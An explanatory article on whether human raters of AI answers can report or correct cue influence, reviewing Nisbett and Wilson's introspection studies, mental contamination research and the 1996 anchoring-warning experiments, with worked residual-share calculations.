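# Whether denials and debiasing instructions remove influence on human raters of AI

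## What counts as influence, denial and correction

People who build or study AI systems routinely rely on raters, meaning anyone who scores an answer, labels it, compares it with another or checks it for mistakes. A cue is something that can affect a rater's judgement even though it should not, such as a number seen a moment earlier, a label already filled in, or an answer's length or confident tone. Two obvious remedies are to ask raters whether the cue swayed them, or to tell them to ignore it. Experiments can test both if the terms are defined exactly.

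A rater might be asked to score a chatbot's answer from 0 to 100 while her screen shows a score of 75 suggested by a second language model. If she reads the answer, types 72 and says that the suggestion made no difference, she may be right. She might have typed 72 without the suggestion, but she might also have typed 60. Neither she nor anyone watching her can check, because she has not scored the answer without seeing the suggestion.

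Developers can use scores like hers to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, they start with a language model that can follow questions and collect people's preferences between answers. They use those preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of people, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A cue that moves many raters the same way can therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour. The feedback may be a yes or no, a ranking of several answers, or free text, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that human bias can enter at several points while it is being collected.

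Ratings are also used to compare finished models, as on public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes, and to check automated judges. *JudgeProfile* (2026) uses recorded human preferences as reference labels in a study of 21 language models acting as judges. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) validates a single automated judge against 1,318 ratings from 15 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Other raters work under contract. Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ its "quality raters" and that their ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, according to a report reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

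### Influence as a comparison

Influence is the difference between the judgement a person makes with the cue and the one they would have made without it. Only one of these judgements is made, and asking the rater to score the answer again with the suggestion hidden does not reveal the other, because she has already seen the suggested 75 and committed herself to a score of 72. A colleague's score without the suggestion is not a reliable substitute either, because the colleague may be a harsher marker.

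The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke have argued that introspection often fails to get round this problem. In their 1994 review, *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, they defined mental contamination as unwanted judgements, emotions or behaviour that result from unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2012), a chapter first published in 2002 that updates the review, gives the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm. She interviews a young African-American attorney, finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, argues against hiring him, and then wonders whether his race affected her opinion. She knows what her opinion is but can't observe how she formed it, and a colleague who sat in on the interview would be no better placed to say what she would have thought of a white candidate with the same manner.

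Researchers cannot observe the same judgement both with and without the cue, so they estimate the cue's average influence across raters instead of its influence on a single judgement. They randomly assign raters to see the cue or not. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally strict, knowledgeable and tired, so the difference between their mean scores estimates the cue's average influence.

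*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a comparison can detect. In the experiment, 162 people each worked with one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, when they had only the description to go on, people who had read the flattering version rated its intelligence at a mean of 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the quality of what people produced with the model depended on its true capability and not on the description. Any participant could have claimed to be judging the model on its merits, and no one could have disproved this from that person's score alone. Because all three groups read a description, the study measures how the effects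 of different descriptions compare, but not how people would have rated the models without one.

A denial is a rater's report that the cue had no effect on his or her own judgement. Evidence that the group was influenced does not by itself show that a rater's denial is false. Suppose that suggested scores raise the mean by 10 points. Every rater may have moved by 10, or half may have moved by 20 and the other half not at all. In the second case, half the raters could truthfully deny being influenced.

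To test denials, researchers can compare the mean score of people who saw the cue and reported no effect with that of people who never saw it. If the deniers also average 10 points higher, many of their denials are probably wrong. This comparison is weaker than the original one because people were randomly assigned to see the cue, but the deniers selected themselves. Someone whose score was low anyway may be more willing to say that a high suggestion had no effect on it. Researchers can also give each rater many answers to score, with high and low suggestions attached at random. This gives an average influence for that rater, though still not the influence on the particular 72.

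A judgement made without the cue is not necessarily a good one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who annotate training data often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever the context offers. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The group without the cue provides a baseline for measuring that cue's influence, but its raters may still be responding to other cues.

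### The residual share

Now add a warning, which is information that the cue can bias judgement, perhaps with a request to avoid the bias. A study of warnings needs at least three groups: a control group that sees no cue, an unwarned group that sees the cue, and a warned group that sees both the cue and the warning. The residual share is the fraction of the cue's average effect that remains after the warning:

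residual share = (warned mean − control mean) / (unwarned mean − control mean)

In an invented example, the control group averages 60, the unwarned group 70 and the warned group 66. The cue raises the average by 10 points without a warning and by 6 points with one. The residual share is therefore 6/10, or 0.6, meaning the warning removes 40 per cent of the effect.

| Warned mean | Residual share | What the warning did, on average |
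|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.2 | Made the influence larger |
| 70 | 1 | Nothing |
| 66 | 0.6 | Reduced the influence |
| 60 | 0 | Removed the influence |
| 57 | −0.3 | Pushed scores past the control mean, an overcorrection |

Because the share is a ratio of averages, it can be 0 even if no warned rater scores as the control group does. For example, half the warned raters could stay at 70 while the other half drop to 50, giving a mean of 60. The share also becomes meaningless when the cue has hardly any effect, since the denominator is then close to zero. Finally, the formula works only if the warning doesn't change scores when there is no cue. If the warning makes people stricter in general, and a warned group with no cue would average 57, then the 66 still includes 9 points of influence and the share of 0.6 overstates the warning's effect. A fourth group, warned but shown no cue, would show whether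 this is happening.

Showing that a warning reduced influence is different from showing that it removed it, and ordinary significance tests obscure the difference. If each group in the example has 100 raters whose scores have a standard deviation of 20, the 95 per cent interval around any difference between two means is about 5.5 points either way. The warned group scored 4 points below the unwarned group, which is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the warning had no effect. The interval for the difference runs from a drop of 9.5 points to a rise of 1.5, and the interval for the residual share runs from about 0.1 to about 1.2. The data are therefore consistent both with a warning that removed almost all of the influence and with one that slightly increased it.

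The same mistake can make a warning look more effective than it is. If the warned group had averaged 64, it would have differed significantly from the unwarned group but not from the control group, and a researcher could have reported that the warning eliminated the bias even though 4 of the 10 points remained. To claim removal, researchers need a confidence interval around the difference from the control group that is narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters. If they would tolerate a gap of at most 2 points, they need roughly 770 raters in each group, even when the observed difference is exactly zero. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) ran into the first version of this problem in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*. Their warned groups did not differ significantly from the unwarned one, yet people who could revise an estimate after a warning did lower it.

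### What a rater needs in order to correct

Correction is a rater's deliberate change to a judgement to offset a suspected influence. According to Wilson and Brekke's 1994 review, people can reliably correct a biased judgement only if they are aware that the bias has occurred, are motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to adjust them. Otherwise, they will either make no correction or get it right only by luck.

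Suppose the managers of the rating project put a notice above the suggested score, saying that suggestions tend to pull scores towards themselves and asking raters to judge independently. Our rater now knows about the bias in general, but according to the review, correction requires her to accept that it affected her score for this answer, and she may not. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, which applies similar conditions to prejudice, likewise requires people to acknowledge that a bias could affect what they do in the given moment. The request to judge independently may add some motivation, as might a bonus for accuracy. But a rater who sincerely believes that the 75 did not affect her sees nothing to correct, however much she wants to be fair, so a mistaken denial can also stop the warning from working.

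The direction of the influence is easier to work out. If suggestions pull scores towards themselves and she stopped at 72, just short of 75, then her own score would have been lower. She cannot tell from the notice how much lower, and it might have been 71 or 50. Wilson and colleagues point out that even people who have been warned about an effect and its direction do not know how far to adjust, so they fall back on their own theories of how susceptible they are.

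The managers could run the experiment and tell all the raters that suggestions add 10 points on average. If every rater then subtracted 10, the group's mean would be right, but raters whom the suggestion had never moved would score 10 points too low. That may be good enough for an average over thousands of votes, but it doesn't help someone who needs to trust the score on one answer.

The rater has only partial control over the cue's influence. She can type a smaller number, but she cannot choose to read the answer as though she had never seen the 75. If the suggestion changed which faults she noticed, subtracting points will not make her notice the ones she missed. A rater who never saw the cue needs no correction, which is the usual reason for keeping raters blind. *From Geometry to Behavior* did this by not telling its raters which condition an item came from.

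The conditions come from reasoning about what correction requires, and the evidence Wilson and Brekke had in 1994 was mixed. In a passage that the economics site Econlib (2010) reprints, they described studies that warned people about biasing information or drew their attention to it. In some studies, awareness eliminated the contamination (a residual share of 0). In others, people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. The passage doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so it can't be used to estimate a typical residual share, but it does show that awareness can remove the bias and doesn't always do so.

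Econlib's commentary adds that economists would be more inclined to see a mixture of under- and overcorrection as evidence of human rationality. That reading has some merit if the errors scatter around the right answer within one task. It is much weaker if one kind of cue reliably produces too little correction and another too much, because raters on a given project mostly face the same cue and their errors will not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues suspected that the direction of the error can depend on the cue. In their explanation, which they called speculative, people who notice that an irrelevant idea is on their minds tend to believe it will affect their judgement, and some overcorrect, while people who have just seen an arbitrary number mostly think it could not affect them and hardly adjust. If this is right, how well a warning works will depend partly on what raters already believe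 about the cue, and they are likely to see a language model's suggestion as more relevant than a random number.

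## Asking people what influenced their judgement: the 1977 studies of Nisbett and Wilson

Much of the doubt about people's accounts of their own judgements goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), two psychologists at the University of Michigan. Wilson later wrote the review of mental contamination with Brekke. Their 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report what influenced a judgement, even seconds after making it. The argument rests on simple experiments in which researchers changed something about a situation, measured how people's judgements shifted, and then asked them what had influenced those judgements.

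### Stockings and a lecturer

The best-known of these studies took place in a shop and was presented as a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. In a companion study with four different nightgowns, the 378 participants also tended to favour those on the right. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to sway people with the smell of the garments.

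Because the stockings were identical, a control group was unnecessary. Without an effect of position, each pair should have received about a quarter of the choices, so position must have influenced some of the shoppers. Others would have chosen the right-hand pair by chance, and their denials were true.

The second study concerns the halo effect, in which a rater's general liking for something influences their ratings of its particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 118 students each watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a noticeable accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion, while in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. Students who saw the warm interview rated their liking for him at an average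 of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 among those who saw the cold one.

Students also rated his other qualities differently depending on which version they saw. Most who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half the first group liked his accent, and the overwhelming majority of the second group disliked it. To check whether visible differences, such as smiling more when friendly, explained the ratings, the researchers showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. The silent interviews could not test whether he had softened his accent in the warm role.

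Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for him had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most said that it had not. Another 56 were asked whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said, on balance, that these traits had made them like him less. This seems to get the causes backwards. Nisbett and Wilson concede, though, that these students could have been partly right if the man's looks and accent really were unattractive. In that case, the students who saw the warm version misjudged what had affected them. Most students stuck to their denials in interviews afterwards. One insisted that she had made up her mind about his appearance before he started talking.

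The experiment had no neutral group to compare with the students who denied any influence, but the effect was large and most students denied it, so it is unlikely that all who did were unaffected. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that rules on blind review and conflicts of interest should not rely on people's assurances that they can judge independently, however honest those people are.

### Where the explanations come from

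People who cannot observe what influenced them mostly still answer fluently when asked, and Nisbett and Wilson's main argument tries to explain why. Someone who says that she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may not have examined her evening. She may have asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody she strongly disliked was there. In the same way, a shopper who has to explain a choice of stockings looks for a good reason to prefer one pair, such as the knit or the sheerness, and rules out its position on the table because that is not a good reason.

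If this is how people explain their judgements, their reports will be right when the theory behind them happens to fit the case. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the correct reason. Reports are likely to be wrong about cues that seem too trivial to matter, including position, order, contrast with the previous item, and anchors. In one unpublished experiment, people said they had relied on an anchor to the same moderate degree whether or not it had moved their estimates.

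People should also make the opposite error and credit a cue that looks important but has no effect. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's filthy crib. Removing the description changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it made the scene more powerful. A rater's admission that a cue mattered therefore needs independent evidence, just as a denial does.

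Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations largely because they expected participants' reports to be wrong, so these studies do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that they were no better at predicting which cues would have an effect than participants were at reporting which cues had one.

To tell real self-knowledge from a theory that happened to be right, Nisbett and Wilson compared participants' reports with the guesses of outside observers, who read only a one-line description of the cue and had no access to the participants' minds. If participants know something about their own judgements that outsiders do not, their reports should be more accurate than the observers' guesses. Nisbett ran this test with Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, which varied whether she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had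 spilled coffee during the interview, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the participant. They judged her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers, who saw no file, answered questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her. The table gives the correlations.

| Judgement | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
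|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows that good credentials count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Neither group did well on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same theories about what influences judgement, and proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

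These correlations are less decisive than they look, because each compares averages for only five details. Treating the five as a random sample gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.85 to 0.91 around the correlation of 0.14. Averages can also hide a participant whose report matched her own judgements but not the group's. In 1978 Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from the job applicant experiment and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They also objected that the general claim was unfalsifiable as stated, because Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report.

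Agreement with observers is an awkward test, because two people can give the same answer when one remembers and the other guesses well. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises the comparison as confounded and argues that an analysis of demand characteristics (hints in an experiment about what answer the researcher expects) undermines the 1977 data. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A false denial may be insincere, and a paid rater may have more to lose than a shopper by admitting that a suggested score swayed her.

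Smith and Miller urged researchers to ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do. In a partial replication of the job applicant study, *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, Beauvois and Cambon (1997) found that people's reports again failed to match the real effects when they read to form an impression, but did match when they read to memorise the material. This is probably because the memorisers had to build their judgement afterwards from facts they could recall, and so had something to report. Someone scoring a chatbot's answer usually forms an impression while reading, as people did in the condition where the reports failed.

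### What there is to remember

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) accepted most of the experimental findings but disputed the lesson that others drew from them. In their model, people can report what they are paying attention to, and for a short time afterwards they can still retrieve much of it. They cannot retrieve what they never attended to, so if asked about it they have to infer an answer. The best reports therefore come from people who think aloud as they work, or who describe a particular decision immediately after making it. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which the reasons people gave fitted where they put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. However, a reason that fits a decision does not rule out another influence that the person failed to notice.

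In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, which Nisbett and Wilson treated as a failure of self-knowledge. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who reached the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. Those who left it out described the answer as arriving all at once, with no intermediate thought to remember.

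Asking promptly is not a complete safeguard. In the choice blindness experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), people picked the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Many did not notice the switch and explained a choice they had never made. The experiment does not test denials of influence, but it shows that a fluent, immediate explanation need not come from a memory of making the choice.

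Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that in experiments that compare groups, no participant experiences the difference between the groups, so none can recall it. In one of the 1977 experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to make a particular answer more likely later. "Ocean" and "moon", for example, were meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. So among 100 students who had learned the relevant pair, about 20 would give the target answer, including about 10 who would have given it anyway. For all 20, the brand comes to mind along with the thought that their mother uses it, so they cannot tell whether they would have given the same answer without learning the pair.

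This explains why people could not know, but it does not make the denials accurate. "I can't tell" would have been a correct answer. A shopper who says position made no difference is claiming to know what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in another order, but she never made that choice and so has no memory of it.

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that the stocking study concerns introspection at all. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, objected that shoppers may have compared the pairs one by one from left to right. If they switched to each new pair as long as it seemed no worse, they would tend to choose the rightmost pair without caring about its position. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study concerns the causes of a decision process, whereas introspection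 should be judged on the process itself. A shopper might accurately report comparing the pairs from left to right and still not know why she compared them that way.

These objections weaken the case against introspection more than they support the denials. If position determined the order in which people compared the items, and that order determined their choice, then position still influenced the choice in the sense that matters to someone collecting ratings. In a reply to Newell and Shanks, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that evidence of unconscious influence is limited by the quality of the questions researchers use to measure awareness, but thought the critics had understated how much evidence there is.

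### Reported and recovered weights

Researchers can avoid the between-group problem by having one person make many judgements. Suppose a rater scores 200 answers that vary in accuracy and length. A regression estimates the weight she gave each feature from how much her scores change with it while the other stays fixed. If she says accuracy counted for 95 per cent and length for 5, but the regression gives 70 and 30, she has underestimated the effect of length on her scores.

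Early studies did this with clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, and with stockbrokers who assessed shares from figures such as earnings ratios. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and judged self-insight to be poor. Every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies between reported and recovered weights. Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost all the studies had also found at least some correspondence.

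Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were repeating what they had been taught. A clinician has learned which test scores indicate severe illness, and could list the proper weights before seeing any patients. To separate insight from training, they proposed asking judges for their weights in advance, or asking a stockbroker's colleague what weights the stockbroker uses. If those answers predict the stockbroker's judgements as well as his own report does, his report adds nothing to what an informed colleague could have said.

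In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a study of stated preferences about chatbots, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe self-insight in this line of research as real but partial, and dependent on how researchers measure it. They add that a poor match between stated and measured criteria need not mean poor insight. The judge may be inconsistent from case to case, or the researcher may have measured something the judge didn't have in mind, such as word count instead of thoroughness. A rater's account of her main criteria can therefore be informative, but it is much weaker evidence that a minor cue had no weight.

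### Seeing the bias in other people

In several of the older experiments, people thought the researchers' explanation probably applied to others but not to themselves. In one, participants took a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling, and then received a series of electric shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame those symptoms only on the shocks. Only 3 of the 12 interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the theory, participants typically found it interesting and thought many people probably would react that way, but said they had not.

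People sometimes deny that an influence affects anyone, not just themselves. Experiments on emergencies have found that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. When researchers described those experiments to outsiders without giving the results, the outsiders predicted that the presence of others would affect nobody, themselves included. People may deny an influence on everyone when they have no theory to explain it, then accept that it affects others, but not themselves, once they hear a convincing theory.

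Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this pattern in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). In their surveys, people rated themselves as less subject to a range of biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Any one student's claim might be true, but the students in a class cannot all be less biased than the class average. In a follow-up study, some participants rated themselves as better than average. The researchers then explained how a common bias could have inflated such ratings, but these participants still tended to insist that their own ratings were accurate and objective. A warning that explains a bias clearly may therefore persuade raters only that it affects their colleagues.

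## Warning people about an arbitrary number: the 1996 anchoring experiments

An anchor is a number that people see before making a numerical judgement, and the anchoring effect is the shift of that judgement towards it. Anchors are useful for testing denials and warnings because researchers can choose a number that is plainly irrelevant to the question and measure its influence in the same units as the answer. People who rate AI output may see such numbers all day, in item IDs, word counts or the score they gave the previous answer.

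The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10 and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

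Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people adjust from a starting point and stop too soon. They found the same pattern when people produced the starting point themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Others saw the same numbers in ascending order, so their first few multiplications gave smaller results, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

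In the wheel experiment, though, the researchers told people to start from the number, so those who stayed close to it were partly following instructions. In five experiments with University of Virginia students, Wilson and colleagues tested whether an arbitrary number would also affect people who had no reason to use it. They also asked people whether the number had influenced them, offered a prize for accuracy, and tried several kinds of warning.

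### Numbers with nothing to do with the question

In Study 1, 116 students took part in a mock quiz show. Those in the anchored groups drew a slip from a bag that supposedly held a large range of numbers, but every slip had 1,930 on it. Students in the control group drew a slip that let them skip the round. Some anchored students judged whether 1,930 was more or less than the number of countries in the United Nations, while others compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of countries, which was 159 at the time. Among students who said they knew little about the subject, the anchor raised estimates even when they had compared it only with the number of physicians.

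Study 2 made the number less prominent. There were 549 students in all, and those in the anchored groups copied an ID number between 1,928 and 1,935 from a sticky note and then checked something about it. Some checked only the colour of the ink. Others checked whether the number had four digits, was greater than 100, or was greater than a number close to it. A final group compared it with the number of physicians in the phone book, which everyone then estimated. Estimates tended to rise with the attention the check required. The direct comparison had a fairly large effect, and checking the ink colour had a small but statistically significant one. Checking for four digits had no significant effect.

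In Study 3, 110 students copied out numbers of around 4,500, supposedly for research on handwriting. They then filled in a seemingly unrelated health survey, which asked how many current students at the university would get cancer in the next 40 years. Students who had copied five pages of numbers gave higher estimates than those who had copied one page of numbers or only words. Copying one page, which had seven numbers on it, had no detectable effect. Seeing an arbitrary number therefore does not always anchor a judgment, and a rater who glances at an item ID may well be right that it made no difference.

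### Knowledge and prizes

In Study 1, the anchor had no effect on students who considered themselves knowledgeable. Wilson and colleagues think these students could recall an answer they believed was correct, so they didn't need to construct one. But the students rated their knowledge after answering, so some may have rated it low because the anchor had drawn them to an answer that looked implausible. In the later studies, the researchers excluded anyone who rated their knowledge above the midpoint of the scale, so those results apply to people who were largely guessing.

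Expertise does not reliably give the same protection. *It's education, not gender* (Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky, 2017) cites experiments in which anchors influenced legal experts' sentencing decisions, even when the experts had experience in the relevant field of law. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) reports that irrelevant anchors also bias people's estimates of their own health risks, and describes the effect as extremely difficult to remove. Someone can know a subject well without having a figure in memory for the case at hand. For example, an expert rater may remember the date of a treaty but still have to construct a score for how clearly a chatbot explained it.

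Beblo and colleagues did find a difference by education in their own experiment. They asked 188 people in Mannheim to name a price for ten minutes of office work, after showing them an example with either low or high prices. University graduates named prices 7.46 euros from the example's average, compared with 2.67 euros for non-graduates. The researchers took this to mean that graduates were less anchored. But someone who wants more money will also name a price further from a low example, so distance from the anchor is a poor measure of its influence.

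Study 4 tested whether people could avoid anchoring if they had a reason to try. Wilson and colleagues offered 58 students a chance to win dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer to one question. For some, that question was about the number of physicians. For the rest, it was about the number of varieties of rice grown in the world, so an accurate estimate of physicians would not help them win. The anchor raised estimates of the number of physicians considerably, and the researchers found no sign that the prize reduced its effect.

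The prize did change how much students thought the anchor had influenced them. They rated its effect on their own answer and on other people's on a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no effect and higher numbers meant it had raised the answer. When the prize was for the rice question, they gave themselves an average of 5.75 and others 5.33. When it was for the physicians question, they gave themselves 5.18 and others 5.63. Trying to be accurate apparently made them feel less influenced than other people without making them any less influenced. This evidence is weak, because only 22 students saw the anchor and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the prize. However, the payments in the wheel experiment support the same conclusion.

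### Seven warnings

Wilson and colleagues reasoned that motivation might not be enough if people did not know how an anchor worked, so in Study 5 they explained this to some participants. They divided 408 students who knew little about how many physicians were in the phone book into nine groups. The control group saw no number. A standard anchored group copied down an ID number, judged whether it was more or less than the number of physicians, and then estimated the number of physicians. Seven other groups did the same but also read a warning.

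Each warning explained, with an example, that a number in people's heads can influence their answers to later questions. It then asked them to "please be careful not to have this contamination effect happen to you". The warnings differed in what they said about the direction of the effect and in when people read them.

| What the warning told people about direction | When they read it |
|---|---|
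| Nothing | Before seeing the ID number |
| Large numbers lower later estimates (false) | Before seeing the ID number |
| Large numbers raise later estimates | Before seeing the ID number |
| The ID number might raise their estimates | Before seeing the ID number |
| The ID number might raise their estimates | After copying it down |
| The ID number might raise their estimates | After comparing it with the number of physicians |
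| The ID number might raise their estimates | After giving an estimate, which they could then change |

All eight anchored groups gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, and they did not differ significantly from one another. The control group's mean estimate was 219 physicians. Students who were warned, before seeing the number, that large numbers raise estimates averaged 487. When the warning named the ID number, students averaged 539 if they read the warning before seeing the number and 501 if they read it just after copying the number down. Students who read the false warning averaged 641. The last group in the table averaged 745 before reading the warning, then lowered their estimates significantly, but still stayed above the control group.

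Wilson and colleagues called the warnings unsuccessful. That is a fair description if success means removing the anchor's influence, but they may have reduced it by a good deal. The 745 came from people who had seen the anchor and had not yet read a warning, so it can stand in for the unwarned mean in the formula for the residual share, the fraction of a cue's effect that remains after a warning. For the group that averaged 487, the calculation is:

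residual share = (487 − 219) / (745 − 219) = 0.51

The groups that averaged 501 and 539 have residual shares of 0.54 and 0.61. At face value, the three correct warnings removed about 40 to 50 per cent of the effect.

These shares are rough, partly because the 745 is the average of only 45 people's answers, which varied enormously. The false-warning group's results also suggest that 745 may be too high. People who believed that the ID number would lower their estimates should have raised them to compensate, yet the group's mean was 641, about 100 lower. Chance could explain this, or any warning might make people more cautious about large answers. No group read a warning without seeing an anchor, so if warnings lowered estimates in general, the anchor's remaining influence was larger than these shares suggest.

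The lack of significant differences between the anchored groups is weak evidence against the warnings, because each group had only about 45 people and the test was made strict to account for comparisons among all nine groups. In a more focused test, the group with the false warning gave significantly higher estimates than the three groups that averaged 487, 501 and 539, so people had evidently used what they read about direction.

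Wilson and colleagues thought it unlikely that students had changed their answers only because they felt they were supposed to, since the answers were anonymous. But even sincere students were adjusting in the direction the warning implied, by an amount they had to guess.

### People who reported no effect

Students in Study 5 rated the anchor's influence on the nine-point scale from Study 4, with averages of 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for other people. The type of warning did not significantly affect their ratings of themselves, but it did affect their ratings of others. Students who read that large numbers reduce estimates rated the effect on others at 4.92, while those who read a correct warning after giving an estimate rated it at 6.06.

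The results from the group that could change its answers are the hardest to interpret. Its members had just lowered their estimates, which suggests they accepted that the number had influenced them somewhat, but their ratings of that influence were not significantly higher than other groups' ratings. Some may have rated the influence on their revised answers, believing they had already removed it.

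An average rating of 5.23 cannot show that people were wrong about how much the number influenced them, because nobody knows what rating would correspond to an increase of, say, 300 physicians. A rating of exactly 5 is easier to test because it amounts to denying any influence. In three of the studies, Wilson and colleagues looked separately at the people who gave that rating.

| Study | Question | Mean estimate among people who reported no effect | Comparison mean |
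|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Physicians in the phone book | 322 | 221 (saw no number) |
| 3 | Students who will get cancer | 3,110 (copied five pages of numbers) | 1,402 (copied one page and also reported no effect) |
| 5 | Physicians in the phone book | 365 | 219 (saw no number) |

All three differences were statistically significant. Most anchored students in the first two of these studies also said the number had not affected them (79 and 86 per cent). In Study 4 only 5 of the 22 did, too few for a useful comparison.

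The people who denied an influence were a self-selected group, which probably made the anchoring effect look smaller among them. In Studies 2, 3 and 5, students with higher estimates tended to report more influence (correlations between 0.21 and 0.30), so those who denied it more often had low estimates. They still averaged well above people who had seen no number. In Study 3, the researchers avoided much of the selection problem by comparing people who denied an influence after copying five pages with people who denied it after copying one.

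We can't tell from the averages how many of the denials were false. Suppose that 9 in 100 of the deniers in Study 5 wrote a number close to their ID number, and the other 91 answered as the control group did. Their mean would still have been about 370. Wilson and colleagues ran their tests on the logarithms of the estimates, which gives extreme answers less weight, so a few extreme guesses are unlikely to explain the whole result, but a minority of strongly influenced people could explain much of it. When discussing Study 2, the researchers acknowledged that some participants might have been aware of the anchor's effect.

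The rating scale may also have produced some unintended denials. It had no option for "don't know", and its midpoint meant "had no effect". A student who didn't know whether the number had influenced her could reasonably have circled the midpoint.

The people in Study 5 who denied any influence seem to have been less influenced than the typical anchored student. Their estimates averaged 146 physicians more than the control group's, whereas those of the three groups that read a correct warning before the comparison averaged between 268 and 320 more. Reporting this difference did not require insight into their own thinking, because a student who had written a modest number could infer from it that the anchor had little effect. Wilson and colleagues made the same point about the correlation between estimates and reported influence.

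*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) reports an experiment in which people's comments on the anchor were actively misleading. The anchors came from participants' Social Security numbers, and about a third of participants later said they had considered the anchor informative. The correlation between anchors and answers was about four times weaker among these people than among the rest. Considering a number informative is not quite the same as admitting its influence, but a researcher who discarded these people's answers to remove anchoring would have kept the people who showed more of it.

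### Telling people to disregard the anchor

All the anchors in the 1996 studies were high. Wilson and colleagues saw no reason to expect low anchors to work differently, although they noted earlier evidence that high anchors have larger effects, possibly because many estimates can rise further than they can fall. For example, an anchor of 1,930 can raise a guess of 200 physicians in a town by many hundreds, but a low anchor can reduce it by at most 200.

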